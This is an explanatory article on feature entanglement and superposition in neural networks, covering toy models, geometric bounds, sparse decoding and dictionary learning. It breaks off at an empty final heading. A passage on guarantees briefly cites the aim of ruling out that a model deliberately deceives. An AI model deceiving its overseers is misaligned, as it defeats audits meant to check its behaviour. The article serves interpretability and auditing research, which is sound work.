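# Feature entanglement in neural networks and what it means for guaranteeing how they process inputs

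## What does it mean for features to be entangled?

Feature entanglement is a mismatch between the parts of a neural network that an observer can inspect and the properties of the input that the network represents. Often one unit helps to represent several properties, or many units share in representing one. An observer can read the value of any unit, but these values would only amount to a description of what the network had picked up from its input if each unit stood for one recognisable property, such as "this text is French". Entanglement is studied in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of machine learning that examines the internal computation of networks as well as their outputs. It matters to anyone who has to audit a model for hidden or unwanted behaviour and its causes.

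### Neurons, layers and the residual stream

A neural network is a long calculation made of simple steps. A neuron takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common one is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Neurons that take the same list form a layer, and the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the weights by adjusting them over many examples until the outputs come close to the desired ones. People therefore specify how a model learns without specifying what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

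For each input, a layer produces one number per neuron, and this list of numbers is the layer's activation vector. The vector can be thought of as a point in space. Two neurons give a point on a sheet of graph paper, three give a point in a room, and several thousand give a point in a space we can't picture, though lengths and angles follow the same rules there.

The language models behind ChatGPT and Claude are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running activation vector for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds something to it. Attention modules move information from one token to another, while MLP layers work on each token separately. If h is the residual stream at some token, a standard MLP layer adds the quantity

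W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

to it. The matrix W₁ spreads h over a larger number of neurons, σ (a ReLU in the original design) acts on each of those neurons by itself, W₂ writes the result back into the stream, and b₁ and b₂ are constants. Since every layer only adds, the stream at any depth equals the token's starting vector plus everything that the layers have written so far.

Individual neurons are natural units to study in an MLP layer because the activation function σ acts on each one separately. The residual stream has no such natural axes. Rotating the whole space, and adjusting the weights that read from and write to it to match, would change the numbers in its vectors but not the model's behavior. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls the axes of the MLP layer a privileged basis. A privileged basis makes it reasonable to ask what a neuron means, but the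 answer may not be simple.

### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and can use. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) reports a confusion here between a representation's content and its vehicle, which philosophers routinely separate. The content is what the representation is about, and the vehicle is the thing inside the system that carries the content. For example, if the content is "this text is French", the vehicle might be a single neuron, or it might be a feature direction, a direction in activation space along which the network's activations shift whenever the text is French.

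The idea that networks generally store features in this second way is the linear representation hypothesis. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace much of its appeal to a 2013 finding about word vectors: the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" comes out close to "man" minus "woman", as if one arrow stood for gender. Written out, the hypothesis is that an activation vector is approximately a sum,

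h ≈ a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …,

where each w is a feature direction and each a is the strength of that feature on the present input. To read a feature, one takes the dot product of h with its direction (multiply the two lists entry by entry, then add up), which measures how far h extends along the arrow.

Evidence for the hypothesis that features are directions was mixed from early on. One set of word vectors, GloVe, solved 75% of the analogies in one test and fewer than 30% in a larger one. The strong form of the hypothesis, that every feature has a direction, has clear counterexamples: some language models represent the days of the week in a circle, and some use a spiral for the numbers they add. The weak form, that some features have directions, has much support, but Lee and colleagues object that almost nothing could refute it, since a defender can always reply that a counterexample was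 not one of the "some". They want each claim to name the model, the place in the model, the feature and the data. They also distinguish features that an observer can read from features that the network uses. A probe, a small classifier trained on activation vectors, can show that Frenchness is readable at some layer. Only an intervention, such as changing the activation vector and observing the output, can provide evidence of whether later layers use it.

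Researchers trained a network on records of the board game Othello, then used linear probes to read the state of the board from its activations. Probes that classified discs as black or white were only 62–75% accurate, while probes that classified them as "mine" or "yours" reached 99%. The information had a simple linear form all along, but the first probes used the wrong categories.

### One unit per concept, or a pattern over many

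In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) described two ways to map concepts onto units. In a local representation, each entity has its own unit. In a distributed representation, each entity is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit belongs to the patterns of many entities. They granted that local representations are easier to understand, but argued that distributed ones help a network generalise. For example, if a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, and its patterns for chimpanzee and gorilla overlap, the weight changes that record the new fact also change what it will infer about gorillas. Designers could prevent this by making each pattern perpendicular to all the others, but the network would also lose the generalisation. When the effect is unwanted, it is called interference.

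Hinton and colleagues warned that people who wire up a network by hand using the local scheme, with one unit per concept, easily come to think they understand its behaviour. That behaviour depends on the whole pattern of influences between units, so knowing what each unit represents helps but isn't enough to explain it.

Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, formulated a hypothesis with a more radical consequence. It holds that complex patterns over many units carry the meaning of everyday concepts, that each unit takes part in many such patterns, and that no unit has a meaning comparable to that of a word. If so, a complete, formal and precise account of the system would generally be tractable only at the level of the units, and any account in terms of everyday concepts would have to be incomplete, informal or approximate. Smolensky was describing human intuition,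 which he took such networks to model, and said that he was formulating the view rather than arguing for it.

"Distributed" covers two different ideas, which Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, calls composition and superposition. Elhage and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example from neuroscience, in which a network represents four shapes, each in four colours. A local code needs sixteen neurons, one for each item, such as "red triangle" or "red square". A compositional code needs eight, four for shape and four for colour, and a red triangle switches on one of each. But four on-off neurons are also enough, because they have 2⁴ = 16 possible patterns, one per item. Because this last code has more items than neurons, the patterns interfere when two items appear together.

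### Rotated features and crowded features

A polysemantic neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things. One much-cited neuron in an image classifier, for instance, responds to both cats and cars. Barez and colleagues also require that changing the neuron's value changes the network's behaviour with respect to each of those things. Two small calculations show why such neurons do not prove superposition, though people often take them as proof.

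Start with two neurons, A and B, and two features, "French" and "legal text". In the tidiest arrangement A carries French and B carries legal text. Now turn both feature directions by 45 degrees, which is an example that Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. French lies along (0.71, 0.71) and legal text along (−0.71, 0.71), where the first number belongs to A and the second to B. A text that is French to strength 3 and legal to strength 1 gives

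A = 0.71 × 3 − 0.71 × 1 ≈ 1.41 and B = 0.71 × 3 + 0.71 × 1 ≈ 2.83.

Both neurons respond to both features, so neither neuron's value has a definite meaning alone. Both feature values can still be recovered, since the dot product of (1.41, 2.83) with the French direction is 3, and with the legal direction it is 1. The two directions are still perpendicular, so rotating back by 45 degrees restores the original arrangement exactly. Polysemanticity here depends on the axes the observer chose. Sharing two perpendicular features like this requires negative values, so neurons that rest at zero and never go negative could not do it.

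The second calculation, also from Shi and colleagues, keeps the two neurons and adds a third feature, "verse". The three directions, (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), are 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two is −0.5. If a text is French and nothing else, the reading for French is correctly 1, but the readings for legal text and verse are each −0.5 instead of 0, an error called interference.

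Because the unwanted readings are negative, a ReLU can delete them. The repair works for one feature at a time and then gives out:

| Features present, each at strength 1 | Readings (French, legal, verse) | After a ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| French and legal | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| French, legal and verse | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| None | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

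When two features are present, the network reads each at half its true value. When all three are present, their vectors cancel, so the activation vector is the same as for an empty input and no method of reading it can tell the two inputs apart.

Three feature directions in a plane cannot all be perpendicular to each other, and rotating the plane does not help because it preserves the angles between them. Stretching or skewing the plane does not help either, since two numbers cannot determine three independent ones. This is superposition, in which a network represents more features than its activation space has dimensions, so the feature directions must overlap. Superposition can still work well if the features are sparse, meaning that few of them are present at once.

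When features are rotated, an observer has to find the right rotation, and there can be no more features than dimensions. Under superposition that limit does not apply, and the observer does not know the number of features in advance. Elhage and colleagues point out that superposition also defeats the familiar strategy of identifying a feature, subtracting its direction and continuing with what remains. This strategy works when directions are perpendicular, but when they overlap, each subtraction damages features that the observer has yet to find.

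Polysemantic neurons can also have other causes. One is a non-linear code. If the days of the week were arranged in a circle and two neurons held the coordinates, each neuron would take high values on several neighbouring days, and there would be no separate direction for Tuesday. Another is a compositional code whose components have no everyday names. A network that has to multiply two quantities x and y can use the identity xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, which requires some neurons that track x + y and others that track x − y. Each of those neurons looks like a mixture when tested for x and y, even though the problem has only two dimensions and the network has room to represent them separately. A network that memorises arbitrary data might go further and store each item as a string of on-off values, as in the four-neuron code for sixteen shapes. Whether that is superposition depends on whether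 the items count as features.

Training can also produce mixed neurons when a layer has enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Lecomte and colleagues showing this, and conclude that superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis. Although a layer that stores more features than it has neurons must have some mixed neurons, finding mixed neurons is not enough to show that a layer stores that many features.

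### Processing an input as a person would

People who worry about entanglement often want to know whether a network handles its inputs in a way a person would find intuitive. This can mean at least three things, each with very different requirements for the network. A network that screens loan applications can illustrate them.

The weakest meaning requires only that the network grant and refuse the same loans as a competent loan officer. The network can reach those decisions by any process, including looking them up in a sufficiently large table of stored answers.

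In a stronger sense, the network represents the concepts of income, debt and missed payments, and its decision depends on them. An observer may fail to find these concepts because the network uses others. Barez and colleagues stress that networks may represent things for which people have no words. The network may also use an ordinary concept that nobody had thought to look for, as happened at first with Othello.

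The strongest meaning concerns whether a network reaches its outputs for reasons people would accept. A loan officer might say that an applicant's debts are too large for their income. A network could use the concepts of debt and income but combine them in a way no officer would defend, for example by counting a high income against applicants from one district. Smolensky's paper distinguishes the idea that human intuition works with the concepts people consciously use from the idea that it follows rules of the kind people can state, and his hypothesis rejects both. If he was right, the reasons experts give are often a poor record of how they reached a judgement, so this meaning holds networks to a standard that people do not reliably meet.

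A guarantee is a justified claim about every input in a stated set. The set may be small, such as all images that differ from a given photograph by no more than a slight change in brightness, or it may be everything that a user could type. A good test record covers only the inputs that somebody tried. If a model passes a million tests on inputs drawn at random from some source, we can infer with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than about three in a million inputs from that source. We can't infer anything about inputs from elsewhere, including those that an attacker chooses with care. Testing every input is infeasible even for short prompts, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ prompts of twenty tokens. Barez and colleagues describe the limitation in terms of capabilities, which behavioural tests can show to be present but never to be absent.

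Elhage and colleagues linked entanglement to guarantees because they wanted grounds for confidence that a model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive. The most promising tool they could see was a complete list of the model's features, which would allow statements that begin with "no feature" or "every feature". The list would not be enough by itself, because a model that knows about the world will have features for deception, as it will for theft. A useful guarantee would state that those features play no part in particular computations. Without superposition, an observer could draw up the list, in the easiest case by going through the neurons one at a time. Superposition rules out that method, and they described it as "a clear challenge" to their preferred approach.

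Others claim more broadly that, because neural networks entangle their features, nobody can guarantee that a network processes its inputs as a person would. This claim recalls Smolensky's doubts about exact descriptions in everyday concepts.

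## Why would a network store more features than it has dimensions?

Superposition makes features interfere with one another, but the usual explanation for it is that sharing dimensions causes fewer errors than leaving out rare features. A network that leaves out a feature makes an error every time that feature is present. If two features share a dimension instead, the network makes an error only when both are present at once, which almost never happens when the features are rare.

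### A network that has to copy its input

To test this explanation, Elhage and colleagues trained a network small enough to understand completely. Its input x is a list of n numbers, each giving the strength of one invented feature. The network compresses x into a shorter list h of m numbers and then tries to rebuild x from h:

h = Wx and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Each column of the matrix W is a feature direction, and multiplying h by Wᵀ (W with its rows and columns swapped) gives the dot-product reading for every feature. The list b holds one constant, or bias, per feature. A positive bias can serve as a fixed guess at the average value of a feature the network does not store. If the network does store the feature, a slightly negative bias pushes small interference below zero, and the ReLU sets it to zero.

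In the training data, each feature is present with probability p, independently of the others. A feature that is present takes a random strength between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and an absent feature has strength 0. Sparse features are those with a small p. Training adjusts W and b to minimise the average of

I₁(x₁ − x′₁)² + I₂(x₂ − x′₂)² + … + Iₙ(xₙ − x′ₙ)²,

where the importance I of a feature sets how much errors on it count. For a network that has to tell dog breeds apart, floppy ears would be an important feature.

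Without the ReLU, such a network stores the m most important features in perpendicular directions and ignores the rest, however sparse they are. The interference from one more feature always costs at least as much as the feature brings. With the ReLU, the network behaves in the same way as long as every feature is always present. As Elhage and colleagues made the features rarer, this changed. In one series they gave the network five features and two dimensions:

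- With dense features, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three.
- At p = 0.2 it stored four, as two antipodal pairs, meaning pairs of features with exactly opposite directions.
- At p = 0.1 it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

In a larger series, with twenty features and five dimensions, the less important features started sharing dimensions first and the most important ones last.

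### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case shows where the change comes from. Suppose that two equally important features have to share one dimension, so h is a single number. One option is to store the first feature exactly and guess the average of the second. Since a feature is present with probability p and its strength averages 1/2 when it is, its overall average is p/2. Its square averages p/3. The expected squared error of the guess is the variance of the feature:

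p/3 − (p/2)² = p/3 − p²/4.

The other option is to store the features in opposite directions, with W = [1, −1] and no bias. Then h = x₁ − x₂, and the two outputs are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If only one feature is present, both outputs are exactly right, because the ReLU sets the absent feature's negative value to zero. If both are present, say at 0.9 and 0.4, then h = 0.5 and the outputs are 0.5 and 0. Each is wrong by 0.4, the smaller of the two strengths. The square of the smaller of two such random numbers averages 1/6, so the total squared error averages 1/3 when both features are present. This happens with probability p², so the expected squared error is p²/3.

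Opposites therefore win when p²/3 is less than p/3 − p²/4, that is, when p is below 4/7.

| Probability p that a feature is present | Store one, guess the other | Store both as opposites |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0160 | 0.0008 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 |

At p = 0.05, dropping a feature costs about nineteen times as much as sharing the dimension.

The 4/7 threshold is specific to this set-up. In a version that Shi and colleagues work through, each feature is either 0 or 1, the network outputs 0 for the feature it drops, and the threshold is 1/2. The threshold also depends on how important each feature is. If errors on the second feature count only a tenth as much, the same calculation gives 0.16, because sharing the dimension now risks errors on an important feature to store a minor one.

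A trained network may do better than either option, since it can also adjust the biases and the lengths of the directions. In a comment that Elhage and colleagues published with their paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the case without biases exactly. The best weights were often close to one of the two options but not equal to it. McGrath also found a third arrangement, which is best when both features are common and important. In this arrangement, both directions point the same way, and the network outputs the average of the two strengths for each feature. The loss is also p/3 − p²/4, but no bias is needed.

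Elhage and colleagues describe the switch between arrangements as a phase change, by analogy with freezing. They trained networks of this size while varying p and the importance of the second feature, from a tenth of the first feature's to ten times as much. The second feature was either left out, stored in an antipodal pair with the first, or stored alone in the dimension, and the borders between these outcomes were mostly sharp. In their calculation with fixed candidate arrangements, each arrangement has its own loss curve, and the best weights jump where two curves cross. In McGrath's exact solution, however, the best weights change gradually from one arrangement to the other at some borders.

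The argument extends to any number of dimensions. Suppose a network stores m features at right angles and then adds another, pointing opposite to one of them. The gain is roughly proportional to p and the added error to p². Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) conclude in *Emergent phases of superposition* that when features are independent and sufficiently rare, the best arrangement always uses superposition.

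### How much a network can gain

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) gives a more general condition than sparsity for features to share dimensions. The paper models a layer's dimensions as a limited resource divided among features. The most important features each receive a whole dimension and the least important receive none. Whether those in between can receive a fraction depends on their kurtosis, the average fourth power of a feature divided by the square of its average square. According to Shi and colleagues' summary of the result, sharing helps only if the kurtosis exceeds 3, the value for a bell curve. A feature that is usually zero and occasionally large has a high kurtosis. For example, if a feature is present with probability p and takes any value between −1 and 1 with equal likelihood when present, its kurtosis is 1.8/p, which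 exceeds 3 when p is below 0.6.

Features can also share dimensions in networks that don't use a ReLU. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) proves bounds for networks that raise each reading to an odd power, such as its cube. Cubing leaves a reading of 1 unchanged but shrinks interference of 0.1 to 0.001. In the paper's setup, the features are equally important and symmetric around zero, and the network has no biases.

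The gain is the reduction in error compared with a network that always outputs zeros. Without superposition, the best gain is proportional to pm. With superposition and cubing, it is proportional to pm³, provided that there are more than m³ features and p is below about 1/m³. With ten dimensions, that is a hundredfold improvement, up to constant factors that the proof does not determine. For more common features, the gap between the upper and lower bounds widens, and simulations with 10 and 15 dimensions did not show which bound is closer to the actual gain.

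### The geometry of crowding

Elhage and colleagues trained a model to represent 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions and measured what fraction of a dimension each feature received. The fractions clustered at a few values. Features in antipodal pairs had 1/2 each, and those in triangles had 2/3 because three features shared two dimensions. There were also tetrahedra (3/4), pentagons (2/5) and square antiprisms, in which eight features share three dimensions (3/8). These groups lay at right angles to one another, so each feature interfered only with others in its group.

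These shapes may not generalize well to other networks. Elhage and colleagues thought they looked almost "too elegant to be true" and suspected they were partly peculiar to the toy model. In the model Scherlis and colleagues studied, one large block of overlapping features is sometimes best where the ReLU network would form many small shapes. The arrangement also depends on which features appear together. When Elhage and colleagues made some features appear together, the network tended to put those at right angles, or side by side if there was too little room. It tended to point features that never appeared together in opposite directions.

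Whatever arrangement training finds, it has to respect a limit that Lloyd Welch proved in 1974. If n directions of length 1 share m dimensions, and n is larger than m, then at least one pair has a dot product, ignoring its sign, of at least

√((n − m) / (m(n − 1))).

When a network stores more features than it has dimensions, some of their directions must overlap. For n directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the squared dot products over all ordered pairs, including each direction with itself, add up to at least n²/m. Pairing each direction with itself contributes only n, so overlaps between different directions must supply the rest. For 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions, the squared overlaps of a feature with all the others must add up to at least 7 on average, so some pair must have a dot product of at least about 0.041 in absolute value. For three directions in a plane, the corresponding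 minimum is 0.5, which directions 120 degrees apart achieve exactly.

An overlap of 0.041 sounds harmless, and it is when only one other feature is present. However, interference accumulates. In the approximation that Guo and colleagues use, its variance is the number of active features, times their average squared strength, times the square of the Welch bound. With 4,096 features in 512 dimensions and all active features at strength 1, the typical interference on a reading is then

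- about 0.13 with 10 active features,
- about 0.41 with 100, and
- about 1, as large as a feature at full strength, with 585.

These are typical sizes, and they depend on positive and negative overlaps partly cancelling. Some inputs cause much more interference. Even if every pair of features overlapped by only 0.041, 25 active features whose overlaps all had the same sign could produce interference as strong as a real feature. A guarantee has to cover such inputs as well as typical ones.

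A network has to read features from sums of many directions, so the number of features it can recover depends on how many are active at once and on how it reads them. The often-quoted fact that a space has room for exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions can mislead because it only concerns pairs of directions.

Guo and colleagues examined what training does with this trade-off at a larger scale, using up to 10,000 equally important features. In one set of runs, an average of 50 features were active at once. Narrow networks split the full set of identical features into two groups, representing one with directions of ordinary length and the other hardly at all. They still always stored more features than they had dimensions. The stored group grew with network width until it included every feature.

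The explanation is again a trade-off between two sources of error. Leaving out a feature adds the same error at any width, while storing it exposes the network to interference, which shrinks as the width grows. If k of n features are active on average, the two errors balance at a width of around k log(n/k). For 50 active features out of 10,000, this is about 265 dimensions, up to a constant factor. Above that width, the error falls in inverse proportion to the width and grows roughly with the square of the number of active features. When some features are rarer than others, the network adds the rarest last. A slightly too narrow network would therefore tend to lack the features that an auditor would have most trouble finding in a sample of ordinary inputs.

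### Mixed neurons without a shortage of room

The compressed list h has no activation function, so like the residual stream it has no privileged basis, and strictly speaking the results so far are not about neurons. Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained versions with a ReLU on the hidden layer. With ten features and five neurons, features lined up with individual neurons when the features were common, and neurons became polysemantic as the features became rarer. At intermediate rarity, some neurons carried one feature while others in the same network carried several.

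In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) explain how neurons can become mixed even when there are enough of them for each feature to have its own. They call this incidental polysemanticity and trace it to the random weights at the start of training. They trained a network much like the toy model, with at least as many neurons as features, and added a penalty that favours representing each feature with a single neuron. At the start, each feature happens to be slightly better aligned with one neuron than with the others, and training amplifies this lead until that neuron is the only one representing the feature.

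In a layer of m neurons, two given features have a 1 in m chance of starting with their strongest weights on the same neuron. If those weights have the same sign, the features interfere and the neuron stops representing one of them. If the signs are opposite, which happens half the time, the ReLU on the output removes the interference and the neuron can represent both. Over all pairs of n features, this predicts about n²/4m polysemantic neurons. For 256 features, that is 64 such neurons in a layer of 256, and still about four in a layer of 4,096. Experiments over that range of widths agreed with the formula.

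However, the training data never contained two features at once, so sharing a neuron did not increase the loss. If the features did appear together, sharing would add a loss like the p²/3 of the antipodal pair, and a spare neuron could remove it. Training would then favor separating them, though only weakly if both were rare. Lecomte and colleagues present their account as an addition to the theory of superposition, not a replacement for it.

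Unfinished training can look like superposition too. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a rerun of the toy experiments in which some networks had a dimension available for every feature. After 1,500 training steps, those with very sparse features had not given every feature its own dimension, but after 8,000 steps they had, and the error was close to zero. A rare feature appears in few batches of training data, so the network needs longer to learn it.

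In a language model, a neuron may also look mixed because of the examples researchers use to test it. A neuron that responds to texts about rivers and texts about money may be responding to the word "bank" in both. It would then have one fairly simple function and look mixed only because of the observer's list of concepts. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) identifies shared word forms such as "bank" as a confound in measures of superposition.

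### From toy models to language models

The toy experiments show that training can produce superposition and that, under stated conditions, superposition lowers the error, but they cannot show that a language model meets those conditions. The experimenters decided in advance what the features were, made them sparse and mostly independent, and built a network that adds them up as directions. If a language model represents some property as a circle, a spiral, or some form nobody has thought of, we can learn little about that property from the toy model.

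The toy network's task also differs from a language model's. The toy network has to reproduce each feature in proportion to its importance, and most of the theory covers only storage. A language model has to predict text, so training doesn't favor keeping features that don't help with prediction. It also has to compute new features from old ones.

The details of the toy results also depend on design choices. Several outside researchers reproduced the basic findings, but Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that the phase diagrams looked quite different with other activation functions. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition and the mixture of clean and polysemantic neurons to carry over to real networks, but were much less sure that the geometry would.

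Prediction errors provide some indirect evidence. Guo and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Liu and colleagues that the prediction error of openly available language models falls roughly in inverse proportion to their width, as the toy theory predicts for networks that store all their features. Shi and colleagues accept the fit but note that its mechanism remains to be established. Other causes could produce such a curve, and it doesn't identify a single feature or show which neurons, if any, are mixed.

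## Can overlapping features be read back, and can a network compute with them?

Whether overlapping features can be read back depends on both the features and the decoder, which estimates each feature's value from an activation vector. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with an antipodal pair, two features that point in opposite directions along one dimension. Each feature is either on or off, so the activation is a single number h that is 1, −1 or 0. A linear decoder can only multiply h by a constant and add another. It explains at most half of the variance of either feature, however rare the features are, because h depends equally on both. A decoder with a ReLU explains 1 − p/(1 − p) of the variance, where p is the probability that a feature is on. This is 95% at p = 0.05.

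*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) distinguishes linear superposition, where a linear decoder can recover a feature to a chosen accuracy, from non-linear superposition, where only a non-linear decoder can. A linear probe may miss a feature in non-linear superposition, so a poor probe score does not show that the feature is absent.

### How wide a layer has to be

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, calculate how many dimensions a layer needs if a linear decoder has to work on every permitted input. There are n features with strengths between −1 and 1, and at most k of them are active at once. The decoder has one fixed probe vector per feature and reads the feature by a dot product. Every reading must be within ε of the true value. Even with the best possible choice of feature directions and probes, the number of dimensions has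 to be at least of the order of

(k² / log k) × log(n/k),

and k² log n is enough, up to constant factors that depend on ε. The lower bound requires n to be large compared with k. The width therefore grows almost with the square of the number of features active at once, but only with the logarithm of the total number. A layer can hold exponentially many features if few of them are active together.

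The upper bound comes from choosing feature directions whose pairwise overlaps are all less than ε/k, so that the total interference from k active features stays below ε. Random directions achieve this for n features with about (4k²/ε²) ln n dimensions. For a million features, 10 of them active, and an error of at most 0.5, that is about 22,000 dimensions. With 100 active features it is 2.2 million, more than the one million needed to give every feature its own dimension. This simple construction is certain to work at these widths, but better constructions may need fewer dimensions.

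The lower bound starts from a table of how strongly each probe responds to each feature. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, and its rank (the number of independent rows) cannot exceed the number of dimensions. A theorem by Noga Alon shows that a table with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have a high rank. If there are too few dimensions, every large group of features must therefore contain a pair that interferes. By a counting argument, some probe responds by more than ε/k to at least 2k other features. At least k of these responses have the same sign, so an input with exactly those k features makes that probe's reading wrong by more than ε.

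The probe for a feature can point in a different direction from the feature itself. Suppose "French" lies along (1, 0) and "legal text" along (0.6, 0.8), which overlap by 0.6. The probe (1, −0.75) gives 1 for French and 0 for legal text, and the probe (0, 1.25) gives 0 for French and 1 for legal text. Garg and colleagues construct an extreme case in which all feature directions are nearly parallel and each is nearly perpendicular to its own probe, yet a linear decoder reads every feature accurately. If the probes and feature directions all have length close to 1, each probe must nearly coincide with its feature's direction. Otherwise, a direction that reads a feature well may be a poor choice for changing it.

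Adding a bias and a ReLU to the decoder hardly reduces the width needed for a guarantee. Garg and colleagues prove the same lower bound for on-off features even when the decoder only has to decide which features are present and may apply a bias and any increasing activation function. Such a function cannot change the order of the readings, so if some input without the feature gives a higher reading than an input with it, no threshold separates the two. The ReLU in the antipodal pair greatly lowers the average error, but the decoder still fails whenever both features are on.

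Sparse optimisation does better because it uses the fact that few features are active. The best-known method, basis pursuit, considers every list of feature values that would produce the observed vector and picks the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum. Garg and colleagues quote a classical result from compressed sensing, the study of such problems, that with suitable directions a width of order k log(n/k) is enough to recover every list of at most k active features exactly. Directions are suitable if no combination of up to 2k of them comes close to cancelling out. If one did cancel, two different lists of k features could produce the same vector. Random directions meet this condition with high probability, but Shi and colleagues point out that someone would have to check the directions in a trained network.

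Linear decoding requires a width quadratic in k only when it must succeed on every input. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) shows that if a small chance of failure is acceptable, a width proportional to k is enough for a linear decoder too, because positive and negative overlaps then mostly cancel.

| Decoder | Inputs on which it must succeed | Accuracy | Width, leaving out logarithms |
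|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | All with at most k active features | Within ε | k² |
| Linear with bias and ReLU | All with at most k active on-off features | Correct on which are present | k² |
| Linear | Nearly all with k active features | Within ε | k |
| Basis pursuit, suitable directions | All with at most k active features | Exact | k |

A network layer can't run basis pursuit, a method for recovering sparse signals, in one step. Elhage and colleagues noted that the decoder in their toy model, a linear map followed by a ReLU, is much less powerful than compressed sensing algorithms. Someone analyzing the network with such an algorithm may therefore be able to recover features that the network's next layer cannot.

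### When nobody knows the directions

The decoders above require the feature directions as input. An auditor usually has only activation vectors and has to estimate the directions from them, a task called dictionary learning. The directions are identifiable if, under stated assumptions, only one set of them could have produced the activations, apart from changes of order, sign and scale. Accurate reconstruction doesn't show that the directions are identifiable. For example, when two features lie along perpendicular directions in a plane, any other pair of perpendicular axes in that plane reconstructs every activation vector just as well.

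Sparsity can reveal which directions correspond to features. If texts are often French or legal but rarely both, most activation vectors lie along two lines, which are the feature directions. If two of many features are active at a time, the vectors lie on planes, and the feature directions are the lines where these planes meet.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, turn this idea into a theorem with three conditions:

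- Every activation vector is exactly a sum of feature directions with non-negative strengths, at most k of them active.
- No combination of up to 2k directions comes close to cancelling out.
- Every combination of k features occurs, with sufficiently varied strengths.

Under these conditions, any other dictionary (a set of directions and a rule for when each is active) that reproduces the activations exactly is less economical than the true one. Every such dictionary needs at least k active features on some input, and one with fewer directions than the true dictionary needs at least 2k on some input. A dictionary that reproduces the activations with the same number of directions and at most k active features per input must be the true one.

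Peng and colleagues give the example of someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and might coin the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree standing alone, they would need a second word, "nosidewalk", to cancel half of the first. They would be better off with the words "tree" and "sidewalk".

The conditions are hard to meet. For instance, if "odd" and "even" are both features of numbers, they never occur together, which violates the third condition. No method can separate features that always occur together. The theorem also doesn't rule out larger dictionaries that use k or more features per input, and nobody knows how many features a language model has.

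A second theorem addresses part of this problem by showing that a dictionary that is too small and fits the activations only approximately still recovers the most common features first, if the data are well behaved and the sparsity is set correctly. Peng and colleagues tested this on two models that turn texts into vectors, using sparse autoencoders (networks trained to rebuild activation vectors from a few active units). In dictionaries of roughly 4,000 latents, about 70% of the latents had a match in each of five larger dictionaries, the largest of which had 131,072. Between dictionaries trained on different kinds of text, 26–59% matched, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, an older method that doesn't use sparsity. This agreement fits the theory, but a method could also produce it by making the same mistake each time. Shi and colleagues cite work by Cui and colleagues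 (2025) in which sparse autoencoders recovered the true features only under stringent sparsity, even when training reached the best possible solution.

### From hidden variables to human concepts

*A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) combines identifiability and compressed sensing in a three-step argument for reading human concepts from a network. An earlier preprint, *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025), gives the details.

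The first step assumes that the data come from hidden variables, such as whether an image contains an elephant. Reizinger and colleagues (2024) prove that, for a certain kind of data, a classifier that reaches the lowest possible training loss represents those variables linearly. Klindt and colleagues give an example from an image model, where the vectors for a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball add up to roughly the vector for a picture of both.

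The second step uses sparse coding to undo the linear mixing. The algorithm alternates between using the current directions to estimate which features are active and using those estimates to improve the directions. Finding the best sparse description of a vector is computationally hard in general. Sparse autoencoders replace the search with one linear map and a ReLU, and Klindt and colleagues cite a proof that this shortcut can't achieve the best possible recovery.

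In the third step, people judge whether the results make sense. This assumes that true features are easier to interpret than mixtures of them. In the word intrusion task, for example, people look for the word that doesn't belong among words drawn from one unit. Murphy and colleagues (2012) replaced ordinary word vectors with sparse ones and raised precision on this task from 46% to 92%.

The three steps do not form a proof for a network with superposition. The theorem behind the first step assumes that there are as many dimensions as hidden variables, but the second step is needed because there are fewer dimensions. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They also show that human judgements depend on context. In the list "apple, orange, android", the intruder is "android" if the topic is fruit and "orange" if it is operating systems. If a network uses features for which people have no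 words, the assumption behind the third step may fail even if the first two steps succeed.

A list of active features can also leave out which features belong to the same object, which is known as the binding problem. If a network just adds up the directions for "blue", "triangle", "red" and "square", then a blue triangle with a red square gives the same vector as a red triangle with a blue square. No decoder can work out from that sum which scene produced it, so a network that distinguishes the two scenes must represent more than the four features.

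### Computing with features that overlap

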